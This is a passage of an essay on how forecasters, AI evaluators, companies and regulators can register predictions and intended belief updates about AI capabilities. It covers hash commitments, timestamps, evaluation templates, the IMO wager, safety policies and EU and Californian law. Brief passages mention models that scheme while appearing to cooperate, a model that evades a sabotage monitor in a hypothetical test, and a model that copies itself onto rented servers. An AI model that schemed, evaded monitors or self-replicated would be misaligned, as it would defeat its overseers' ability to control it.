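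Metaculus also comes closest to having a field for an intended update. Its *Conditional Trees* series asks for two probabilities, one for each answer to an indicator question, which together form an intended update. They don't cover a void outcome, and forecasters can revise them while the question is open. An author should therefore copy the probabilities that stood just before the result became known, with the date, into a record that she can't edit. On the other sites she would have to write her intended update in a comment or in a question's description. She should also check each site's current rules on private entries and editing before relying on it.

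Carlini (2024) built a form for AI forecasts. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, he complains that people make confident claims too vague to refute, such as "AIs can never reason". His form has about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a range that the forecaster is 90 percent sure will contain the answer. Forecasters get a permanent link to their answers and can ask for an email every January from 2026 to 2030 with a reminder of their answers and an update on their accuracy.

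A yearly email might have helped with FRI's virology forecasts, which nobody followed up. But answers on Carlini's form are anonymous unless the forecaster chooses otherwise, and readers can't tell whether two anonymous sets of answers came from the same person. The form has no question about intended updates, although forecasters could describe them in the optional comment box.

### Web pages and archives

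People who post a prediction on their own website can edit it later, even with good intentions. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* is a funding appeal by the developer of PRML, a file format for recording the pass mark of an AI test before the test runs. The appeal originally gave the project until 1 December 2026 to get an established testing framework to adopt the format. The deadline is now 1 February 2027, and a paying customer would also count as success. In August, the developer added a note that disclosed both changes and said that a project about fixing criteria in advance should make such changes openly. Without that note, a new visitor would have seen only the later deadline and the easier criterion.

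An independent archive solves most of this problem. The Internet Archive, for example, can save a dated copy of a page, and the page's author can't edit that copy. If the analyst posts her entry on a site known to be hers and archives it the same day, readers can check the date, the wording and the author. They can also see any contradictory entry she has posted publicly. If nothing in the entry needs to stay secret, this may be all she needs.

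Carro and colleagues also suggest a version-control system such as GitHub, which stores successive versions of files. This is convenient for a plan that will change, since readers can see each revision. But the dates in the history normally come from the author's own computer, and an author can rewrite the history, so an outside copy is still necessary.

### Sealing an entry

The analyst may want to keep part of her entry private for a while, for example so that her probabilities don't influence the updates her colleagues register on the same indicator. She can publish everything else and seal the probabilities with a hash commitment.

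A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The most common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The same text always gives the same code, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a code to an unknown text, or to find two texts with the same code.

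The analyst would proceed as follows:

1. She writes the complete entry, including her name and all her probabilities, in a plain text file.
2. She has her computer generate a random string of 32 characters, again using digits and the letters a to f, and adds it as the last line.
3. She computes the SHA-256 code of the whole file.
4. She publishes the code under her name, together with the parts of the entry that aren't secret.
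5. She keeps the file unchanged, with a backup.
6. When her colleagues have registered their own updates, she publishes the file. Anyone can compute its code and compare it with the one she published.

The random string is there because her probabilities are easy to guess. The entry has four, her present one and three updates. If each is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, there are 101⁴, or about 104 million, possible combinations. Without the string, a colleague who knew the rest of the text could insert each combination, compute the code and see whether it matched. At a million attempts per second, this would take less than two minutes.

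With the random string, the colleague must also guess which of 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings the analyst used. Trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, even at a trillion attempts per second. The string doesn't help the analyst cheat, because she would have to find a different text and string that gave the code she had already published, which is also far beyond any computer.

Honest analysts are more likely to have trouble with formatting. If a text editor adds a space or changes the line endings, the code will no longer match, and they won't be able to use it to prove what they predicted. PRML avoids this by putting its fields into a fixed form before computing the code. The program that does this, falsify, comes with an example file that becomes 316 bytes of text, with a code that begins 9cb2a71b on any machine.

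### Dating the code

A hash proves that a text hasn't changed since its author published the code, but the code contains no date. If the analyst posts it on a site she controls, readers may suspect she backdated the post. She can address that suspicion with an archived copy or with trusted timestamping, usually under the RFC 3161 standard. For a timestamp, she sends the code to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and digitally signs the result. The authority never sees her text, and anyone can check the signature later.

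This only works if the authority is honest and its signature can still be checked years later. The appeal on Manifund budgets 3,000 dollars to ensure that a PRML receipt from 2026 can still be verified in 2036, after services and signing keys have changed. Long-term verification matters less for the analyst, whose window closes after a year, than for FRI's questions about 2030 or 2100.

OpenTimestamps is a free system that doesn't depend on a single authority. It combines codes from many people by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one code is left. It records that code in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. The analyst keeps a small file of the codes combined with hers at each step, so anyone can retrace the path from her entry to the ledger. Even with a million codes, the path has only about 20 steps. To fake the date,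 someone would have to rewrite the ledger. The recorded time may be a few hours off, which hardly matters for a one-year window.

Neither method proves who wrote the text, since anyone can submit a code. The analyst should therefore put her name in the file and publish the code from an account that people know is hers.

### Sealed entries that nobody opens

Timestamps also don't prevent contradictory entries, and may even make them easier to produce. Suppose a pundit chooses five warning indicators and seals 32 predictions, one for each combination of yes and no. A year later, he opens the one that is right on all five, with its genuine timestamp, and deletes the other 31. He could do the same with intended updates by sealing 101 entries, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and later opening whichever one suits him.

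A sealed prediction is convincing only if readers know how many others there were. The author can keep one public, numbered list of every code, with a date by which she will open each entry. Readers should ignore any prediction that isn't on the list, and count any that she doesn't open by its date as failed. She then gains nothing by secretly sealing other predictions. She can also put all her predictions into one file and publish a single code for it, so that she can't prove one without revealing the rest.

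None of this stops someone from keeping several lists under different names and later drawing attention to the best one. A list is more convincing if it comes from a person or organisation that readers already knew when it appeared.

### Leaving the text with someone else

Some entries are too sensitive to publish even after the result is known. A biosecurity entry might specify which laboratory step an AI model would have to teach a beginner, and a company's entry might describe a model it hasn't announced. A hash would keep the text secret, but readers could check the entry against the hash only if the author later released the text.

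An author can instead deposit the text with a third party. Carro and colleagues' protocol allows private registrations that go only to secure third parties or a review board. The third party can confirm when it received the entry, who sent it and how many others the same author has deposited. It can also open the entry on the agreed date even if the author no longer wants it opened, which a hash can't ensure. Shell's planners, for instance, could have left their list of possible Soviet reformers with a law firm. Years later, the firm could have confirmed that Gorbachev was on the list and said how many other names it included, without revealing those names.

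Outsiders then have to trust the depositary, which should have no stake in the result. It is best to combine the two methods by depositing the text and publishing its hash, so that neither the author nor the depositary can alter it unnoticed. The deposit agreement should specify when the depositary will open the entry, who may read it, and what the public will learn. For a dangerous biology entry, the depositary might publish only whether the threshold was met and what the author had promised to believe.

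Some companies may already have an arrangement like this. An assurance firm, which tests AI systems for clients, told PRML's developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. The developer calls this the strongest objection he has heard to his project. The objection holds for the firm and its client, who each have a copy of the plan, but everyone else still has to trust them that the criteria were fixed in advance.

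### A registry for AI test criteria

Carro and colleagues write that AI evaluation will need a repository of registrations and results, but leave open who should run it. PRML already has a small public registry. Before a test, the developer or evaluator fills in nine fields, including the measure, the threshold, a code for the test data and the random seed. The software computes the SHA-256 code, and the registry can add a timestamp and an entry in a public log. After the test, a checking program reports that the model passed, that it failed, or that someone tampered with the file.

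The developer claims only that this proves the pass mark came first. PRML can't yet link a registered pass mark to evidence from the test run meant to check it, and he wants 13,000 dollars to add this feature. He says adoption is close to zero, and no paid trial had gone ahead by late August 2026.

He has some evidence that pass marks often go unreported. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme, asks participants in writing to publish their thresholds. He read all 29 of its published case studies from 2025 and 2026 and could work out the decision rule in only three, one of which gave an explicit number. An independent count would be more persuasive because he is raising money to solve this problem, but he has published his reading of each document so that others can check it.

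PRML would suit a laboratory that runs its own test better than it suits the analyst. She doesn't have METR's full set of tasks, so she can't compute a hash of the test data, and METR chooses how to run the test. The format also covers whether a model passed, but has no obvious place to record what anyone would conclude from the result. She can still use its method, since SHA-256 works on any text.

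### PREP-Eval

PREP-Eval is a fuller template for people who run AI evaluations, especially small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluators state why they are running the evaluation, who will use the results and exactly what they are testing. They list their resources, constraints and assumptions, and plan for what might go wrong.
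2. **Design.** They review the available tests, choose one for a better reason than its popularity, and specify how they will analyse the data.
3. **Project plan.** They write a timetable, let the team review it, and submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** They try out the test on a small scale, document any changes, and then run it in full.
5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis, estimate the uncertainty and look into unusual results.
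6. **Conclusions and review.** They draw conclusions, decide on next steps and submit a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

The minimum is the registration at the end of phase 3 and the final report at the end of phase 6. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that evaluators can explain clearly, and they expect evaluators to revise earlier phases.

They also make it harder to run a study first and register it afterwards, which timestamps can't prevent. If outsiders comment on the plan and require even a small change, an evaluator who has already finished the study will have trouble complying. The analyst could likewise ask her judge to comment on the draft before she registers it. But she doesn't run the test, so a requested change wouldn't reveal whether she already knew METR's result. The comments would mainly help her find gaps in the wording.

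There is little evidence yet of how well PREP-Eval works in practice. Carro and colleagues applied it to five published studies after the fact and to one hypothetical case. They don't recommend it for evaluations with very short deadlines, or for routine ones with settled methods. It is also less suitable for studies of how much AI helps people, such as the Active Site trial.

Someone registering a warning indicator would have to change the protocol in two ways. First, the instructions have evaluators remove sensitive or irrelevant details, such as team members and exact timelines, but a warning entry needs a named author and exact dates so that readers can tell who promised to update and when the window closed. Second, the protocol would need a step where evaluators state what each result would lead them to believe. It already has them state what would make the evaluation a success, but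 that is mostly about whether the measurement is reliable and useful.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that gathers published AI test results and shows readers what information is missing from each. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard tests). To decide what a good report should contain, they drew up a detailed checklist from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on AI evaluation.

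The checklist calls for two preregistrations. Before anyone builds the test, its designers should publish a plan that lists what the test will measure, what kinds of task it will contain and what claims it is meant to support. Before anyone runs the finished test, the evaluators should register their hypotheses, methods, thresholds and decision rules. During the run, they should log each deviation with its time and reason.

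Two further items come close to an intended update. In one, evaluators register the performance they expect and explain how that expectation will limit their interpretation of the result. In the other, they state which outcomes would lead to which actions, such as releasing a model or holding it back. But as with an if-then commitment, an evaluator could complete both items without saying what she would believe after seeing the result.

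Hardly anyone seems to supply even the information that the checklist covers. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a preregistration link, and it was filled in for 0.0 percent of the 635 benchmarks. Some AI tests may still be preregistered. The website takes most of its information from existing databases, which may not record such links, and Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration in its work. But a reader who looks up a benchmark on the site will almost never find a plan to compare with the result.

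The cards would be a poor place to keep an entry. The EvalEval Coalition, which produces them, calls the site a "living artifact" and invites corrections to every record. Corrections are sensible for a reference site, but a prediction must stay as it was, so a card should link to a fixed registration elsewhere.

Both templates could hold an intended update with a few extra fields:

- the claim at stake, and the name of the person whose belief is on record;
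- that person's present probability for the claim;
- the probability of each possible result, including a void outcome, if the claim is true and if it is false;
- the probability that the person will hold after each result;
- a space to record, once the window has closed, what the person then believes and why it differs from the plan.

In PREP-Eval, the first four would fit into the phase 2 analysis plan and the last into the final report. In the Evaluation Cards checklist, they could go next to the item on expected performance, which already asks for a single expected result. If evaluators gave separate expectations for the claim being true and for it being false, readers could calculate the likelihood ratio themselves.

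## Commitment devices: wagers, company policies and legal duties

A template can include a space for what the analyst believes once the window has closed, but it can't make her answer honestly. Suppose a model reaches 40 hours in 2027 and the analyst, who registered that she would then move to 63 percent, stays at 30. Her entry shows that she departed from her plan, but she loses nothing unless somebody holds it against her. A commitment device is an arrangement that makes people worse off if they ignore what they said they would believe or do.

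Commitment devices bind actions more easily than beliefs. A regulator or an angry public can punish a company for releasing a model because they can see that it did. They can't see what the analyst believes, so she could announce 63 percent in 2028 and still plan her work as if the figure were 30. A device for beliefs therefore has to attach the penalty to something visible that depends on the belief, such as a public statement or a bet.

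### The olympiad wager

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, looked for something measurable that they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which secondary school students attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their predictions. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits and with a system built before the contest. He gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the same terms. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent for gold. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and, when he didn't, treated his prediction as exactly 16 percent.

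They staked "epistemic credit" instead of money, measured in bits, with each bit standing for a doubling. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If no AI won, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent to Yudkowsky's 84, a ratio of 1.095. By his own numbers, each man expected to gain slightly. Christiano first suggested that, after a gold, readers who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A commenter thought this far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

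Christiano also wrote down how he intended to update. A gold would move him from 25 to perhaps 40 percent on transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040, and from 30 to perhaps 50 percent on a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in what AI can do. These are likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. He gave no figures for the case where no AI won gold, but the averaging rule implies about 24 percent for transformative AI and 28 percent for a hard takeoff. A silver or bronze would change nothing. A gold in only some of the years, without the hardest problem, would move him less in the same direction. The post contains no such updates from Yudkowsky.

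The terms were still ambiguous about when the AI had to exist. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad it attempted. The difference mattered to people betting play money on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader argued in early 2025 that a new OpenAI model should count if it got gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano replied that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

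Before that contest he posted much more detailed terms on Manifold. There would be no partial credit. A company could grade its own model if its conclusion looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would concede if a credible public announcement met these conditions. He would have given about 10 percent, instead of 8, to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The later deadline would therefore have raised his probability by a quarter, and he and Yudkowsky had left the deadline unsettled for more than three years.

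In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The olympiad's own graders certified Google's result, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. He pointed out that extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts could lift a team from below bronze to gold.

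Under Christiano's rule, the sixth problem counted as the hardest, so the event he gave a probability of 4 percent did not happen and the one he gave 8 percent did. According to a later comment under his post, the Manifold question resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". The site dates this to 9 December.

That settled who had won, but neither man seems to have published an account of how the result changed his views. Christiano's registered numbers had also become hard to apply. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his probability by less than the full amount, but not how much less. His starting point was also more than three years old. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that by July 2025 many people had gone well above 40 percent for 2040 on other evidence. An author with a long window can reduce this problem by registering the likelihood ratio beside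 the probabilities. For example, if Christiano had reached 50 percent by the summer of 2025, a ratio of 2 would have taken him to 67 percent. The ratio may also go out of date, but usually more slowly than the starting belief.

### What a stake reveals

A bet for money would have given a little more evidence of what Yudkowsky and Christiano believed. Someone who risks 12 dollars to win 88 is acting as if the event has at least a 12 percent chance. At those odds, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 4 dollars by backing gold (0.16 × 88 − 0.84 × 12), and Christiano could expect to gain 4 dollars by betting against it. Any price between 8 and 16 percent would have suited them both. Taking a bet therefore shows whether someone thinks the event is more or less likely than the price implies, and people who don't mean what they say have a reason to decline.

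The market price can mislead when a bet takes years to settle, because fewer people are willing to bet against a bad price. In 2022 one trader pushed the Manifold question down from 58 to 40 percent. He thought the bet was a bargain but complained that it would tie up his funds for a long time. Both figures were far above the probabilities that Christiano and Yudkowsky had given.

A wager also obliges the loser only to pay, which he can do without changing his mind. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a cash bet on much the same event, with a named adjudicator in case of dispute. One question it discusses is "how to turn winning these sorts of bets into people actually updating".

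The analyst could get closer by betting on her intended update. She says she will put the probability of fast automation of AI research at 63 percent if a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, while a colleague who thinks the time horizon is no evidence will stay at 30 percent. They could agree now that, if a model reaches the threshold, each will stake 50 dollars on whether her claim comes true by the end of 2030. If no model reaches it, the bet is off. Once the threshold is reached, she expects to gain 13 dollars if she believes her registered figure. If she believes only 40 percent, she expects to lose 10 dollars but is still committed to the bet. This gives her a good reason to think hard about the number before she registers it, though it can't make her believe it afterwards.

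### Betting on catastrophe

That bet works because both of them expect to be around in 2031 to settle it. Someone who bets that AI will destroy civilisation can't collect if they are right. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a version of this problem when they discussed economic growth. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. Yudkowsky thought such growth was less likely to happen before the world ended, so the clearest proof that he was right might be the world ending. Christiano suggested paying him once the end looked too close for four years of such growth to happen first, but admitted that this was unsatisfying.

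The sceptic usually gets round the problem by paying first. Suppose he gives the believer 100 dollars at the end of 2026, and she repays an agreed sum at the end of 2030 if civilisation survives. At 5 percent interest, 100 dollars would grow to about 122 over those four years. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance should want at least 123, to cover the risk of not being repaid. A believer who gives it a 30 percent chance should agree to repay up to about 174, since she sees only a 70 percent chance of having to do so. Both should therefore accept any repayment between about 123 and 174 dollars.

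The method fails for small probabilities. If one person says 0.1 percent and the other says 1 percent, the range of sums that suits them both is only about a dollar wide. A slightly different interest rate, or a small doubt about whether the borrower will repay, would matter more than their disagreement about AI. Someone who only wants a cheap loan might also take the believer's side of the bet. A bet on a warning indicator is generally better because it can settle while both parties can still spend the money.

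### Company policies

An if-then commitment binds what a company does. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the common pattern. The company names in advance the capability levels at which continuing without more protection would be too dangerous, and it tests its models as it develops them. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company must put adequate safeguards in place or hold back further development and release. Anthropic introduced the first such policy in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to draw up similar policies.

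Many of the early thresholds would have made poor entries. OpenAI's first policy used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, and reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model provided it. Anthropic's 2024 policy had not yet defined the thresholds that would require its next, stricter level of safeguards. Pistillo contrasts such wording with a British government recommendation that companies use specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. Without such observations, a company can keep its commitment by interpreting it generously.

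The policies also went out of date quickly. When OpenAI published its first one in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. About a year later, tests of its o1 model had drawn attention to scheming, which the policy did not cover. A scheming model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

Pistillo proposes replacing the broad levels with "precursory capabilities", the abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For the self-copying model in FRI's question, a company might test separately for the abilities to earn money, rent a server and install a copy of the model there. It could attach a safeguard to each ability instead of waiting for a model that has all three. Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up one list for the whole industry, which would let outsiders compare companies. He also wants policies to require safety cases, which are structured arguments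 that a given system is safe. The policies would then change as those arguments gain or lose support.

Milder abilities are easier to measure and should give earlier warning. But the proposal assumes that they will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ones, which Barnett and Thiergart questioned. A new model might acquire several abilities at once, or do the dangerous thing in a way nobody had listed. More thresholds will also produce more false alarms, and repeated false alarms may make a company slower to respond to later ones.

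A company can withdraw commitments it makes in its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version omits that pledge and relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

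The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little, because less careful developers close behind may build the same dangerous systems slightly later. The case against it is that competition is the main reason a company would skip safeguards, so a pledge that lapses when rivals are close will lapse when it is most needed. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

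Even with a self-imposed policy, employees know what the company expects of them, and managers have to ask before making an exception. If the policy is public, outsiders can also see when the company changes it. But the people who wrote the policy can rewrite it, and the only penalty is whatever customers, staff and governments choose to impose.

The rewrite also shows why a company should register its beliefs separately from its promises. A company might drop a pledge to pause because it no longer thinks the threshold indicates danger, or because it thinks the danger is as great as ever but pausing wouldn't help. If the policy lists only actions, readers have to guess which. If the company had also registered how high it would put the risk once a model reached the threshold, it could keep that number in the new policy, and readers would know that only the plan had changed.

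A company could make later changes harder without giving up the right to make them. It could promise six months' notice, or exempt from a change any model that had already reached a threshold when the change was announced. It could also require the consent of an outside body, such as the third party that holds its sealed entries. The choice depends on how much more the company trusts its present judgement than its future judgement.

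### Legal duties in Europe

A law is harder for a company to change than its own policy. The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a code of practice to help show that they comply, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's enforcement begins.

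*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, comes closer to requiring a registered forecast than any company policy described so far. Signatories must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For each such risk, the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A company at the second tier for biological risk might write that it expects a third-tier model between March and December 2027. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

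The company must give the EU's AI Office its whole safety framework, including these estimates, unredacted and within five business days of approving it internally. The public may see much less, because Samwald and colleagues require only a published summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can also remove sensitive commercial information from that summary, and the estimated date of its next big advance in capability is likely to qualify.

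None of the Code's commitments penalizes a signatory for an estimate that turns out wrong. The preamble states that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". A signatory must give an estimate and justify it at the time, but one that did so would not be breaking a commitment if it expected a dangerous model in 2029 and built it in 2027.

A bad forecast could still have indirect consequences. Companies must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and log the date and reason for each change. The AI Office should therefore end up with a dated series of estimates from each company, which it could score. Samwald and colleagues also require companies to include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been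 in the past. A company that has repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected should arguably leave a wider margin. That is an interpretation, since the wording doesn't mention the timeline estimates.

Another duty is closer to an intended update. Before putting a model on the market, the company must explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the company has grounds to update its report and must assess the risks again. Suppose it argues that a model is safe because its monitor catches sabotage, and lists "an outside test in which the model evades the monitor in 20 percent of attempts" as a condition. If a test then found a rate of 23 percent, the company would have to reconsider its argument. It could still conclude that the model is acceptable, but it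 would have to explain why to the AI Office, which would already have the condition in writing.

### Legal duties in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess models against those thresholds. Developers choose the thresholds, but the state can fine them for failing to follow their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

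These laws give a published promise some legal force while it is in effect, but a developer can still weaken the promise if it does so openly. Unlike the European Code, California's law does not call for developers to estimate when they will reach a threshold. A company can therefore disclose what it would treat as dangerous without saying when it expects to reach that point.

### Testing whether developers can predict

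A regulator could also check whether a company understands its model well enough for its forecasts to deserve trust. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a way to do this, which he calls a prediction evaluation. He describes it for an imagined licensing system in which a developer needs approval before it releases a high-risk model:

1. The developer submits the model with the results of its own tests.
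2. The regulator builds a further set of tests that cover the same kind of task with more varied inputs.
3. It puts the developer in a monitored setting where the developer can't run the new tests, and describes them in detail.
4. The developer predicts, for each test, whether the model will succeed.
5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how the model will behave outside its own tests, and real users will put the model in far more varied situations than any test does. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

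If the model fails 90 percent of the new tests, a developer who predicts failure every time will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing went into training it. A small number of tests also makes it hard to distinguish moderate skill from guessing. If a regulator set the pass mark at 14 out of 20 yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers, someone who guessed would have about a 6 percent chance of passing, but a developer whose true accuracy is 65 percent would have only a 42 percent chance.

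Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more. Developers would then have a reason to predict that their models will succeed at every dangerous task. Chan suggests that regulators also grade the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

He is unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. A worried developer could simply run a wider range of tests, and if they all suggest that the model is safe, it may not matter much that some results were surprising. It may also be that nobody can predict such results well, and then grading individual companies would have little point. Developers could find out with little effort by trying prediction evaluations on themselves.

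A regulator could use the same session to ask for the developer's intended updates as well, before anyone runs the tests.

### Binding oneself to a poor measure

All these devices work by making it harder to change one's mind about what a result means. That is a mistake if the measure is bad, and even a reasonable measure can go wrong in a particular year, as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warned before the contest in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) that some results might create excitement without showing anything new. It concluded afterwards, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), that this had happened.

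The reason was the choice of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty, and the five that the models solved had ratings from 5 to 25. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at or below 25, so the gold medal was unusually easy for a machine to get that year. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in the spring. The sixth problem was rated 50, a rating that only two other problems had received since 2000. Epoch AI concluded that the result showed better reliability but no new ability, and that the failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

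The wager still had value. Epoch AI was asking what the medal added to what people knew in the spring of 2025, while Christiano had asked what it would add to what he knew in 2022, and AI had improved a great deal in between. But a company that had promised in June 2025 to halt development if a model won gold would have halted because of an easy exam. Christiano had recognized part of this problem. He and Yudkowsky chose the wager because it was the disagreement they could find, but he called it a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in and said that it bore little on their deeper disagreements.

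The case for making a binding commitment anyway is that whoever judges the result later may have worse motives than whoever sets the threshold now. A company with a finished model has investors waiting and can find a flaw in almost any threshold. A simple calculation shows when this matters more than the quality of the measure. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by pausing and 10 by releasing a dangerous model, and a model that reaches the threshold has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Under a rule that always requires a pause, the company loses 1 unit. If managers instead decide case by case and correctly release every safe model, the company loses less on average only if they wrongly release fewer than about 26 percent of the dangerous ones. Managers under commercial pressure might well release more than that.

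If the measure is so poor that only 5 percent of the models reaching the threshold are dangerous, releasing them all would cause an average loss of 0.5, half the loss from always pausing. Even careless managers would then do better than the rule. These numbers are invented, and if the harm were catastrophic, the loss from a wrong release would be far more than 10. But a company should generally bind itself more tightly when it has better evidence that the threshold indicates danger.

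As a middle option, a company could promise to pause when a model reaches the threshold unless it publishes its reasons for thinking the measure failed and an outside reviewer accepts them. If the threshold had been an olympiad gold medal, the company could have cited Chen's ratings, which anyone can check. The reviewer would be less likely to accept reasons based on the company's private impression of the model.

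The analyst needs less protection against a poor measure because she can easily change her estimate and change it back. Her main risk is that nobody will ask for her new estimate. She could agree now to send her judge a signed statement of her new probability by the end of February 2028, with a reason for any difference from her entry. The judge would then publish the statement or announce that it did not arrive.

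## Checking the result against the entry

The analyst's window closes on 31 December 2027, and she has until the end of February to send her judge the signed statement. She takes five steps:

1. She retrieves the registered text. If she sealed any part of it, she checks that the file still matches the code she published.
2. She looks up the values on METR's website as they stand on 31 January 2028, and archives a copy of the page.
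3. She applies the entry's rules and declares the threshold met, the threshold not met, or the outcome void. The judge decides any doubtful point.
4. She states her new probability beside the one she intended to hold.
5. She lists every deviation with its reason, including those that made no difference.

She should finish the third step before she starts the fourth. If she first decides how worried she is, she may interpret an unclear rule to fit that decision. For the same reason, the judge should decide without knowing what she now believes.

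### A deviation log

If METR keeps the same tasks all year and no model's 80 percent time horizon exceeds 30 hours, her statement can be a few lines long. Suppose instead that METR replaces its tasks in July 2027. The longest horizon on the old tasks that year is 34 hours. In October, METR reports 46 hours for a new model measured only on the new tasks.

Under her entry, the new tasks count if METR has measured at least ten models on both sets. METR had measured nine by 31 December and eleven by 31 January, and she didn't specify which date applies. If it is the December date, only the old tasks count and the threshold is not met, so her probability for the claim should be 8 percent, the figure she registered for a miss. (She had given a miss a 15 percent chance if her claim was true and a 75 percent chance if it was false, after setting aside some probability for a void outcome.) If it is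 the January date, the threshold is met and her probability should be 63 percent.

The judge chooses January because the entry already uses that date for corrected values. The ruling is sensible, but the judge made it knowing what result each choice would produce. The analyst could have avoided this problem by registering an amendment in July, when METR had announced the new tasks but had not published any values from them. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form on which machine-learning researchers can record such changes. They complete the first part before training a model and the second after training but before testing, when they report what has changed since the first.

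The analyst also finds that she doesn't believe 63 percent. The new tasks seem to her less like real research than the old ones, so a long horizon on them is less surprising if research is not about to be automated. She had given a hit a 60 percent chance if her claim was true and a 15 percent chance if it was false. She now thinks the second figure should have been 21, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 4 to about 2.9 and her new probability to 55 percent. Her log reads:

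| What the entry said | What happened | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks count if ten models overlap (no date given) | The judge applied 31 January 2028, after METR had published the results | The entry uses that date for corrected values | Met instead of not met; intended belief is the 63 percent registered for a hit instead of the 8 percent registered for a miss |
| Belief of 63 percent after a hit | She holds 55 percent, a figure she chose after the result | The new tasks are less like research | 8 points lower |
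| The judge decides by 28 February | The judge decided on 3 March | Illness | None |

The first line records a gap in the entry more than a departure from it, but it belongs in the log because the result depends on it. The last column lets readers undo any decision they disagree with. Readers who think the judge chose the wrong date can hold her to the 8 percent she registered for a miss, and those unconvinced by her complaint about the new tasks can hold her to the 63 percent she registered for a hit.

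### What happened in medicine

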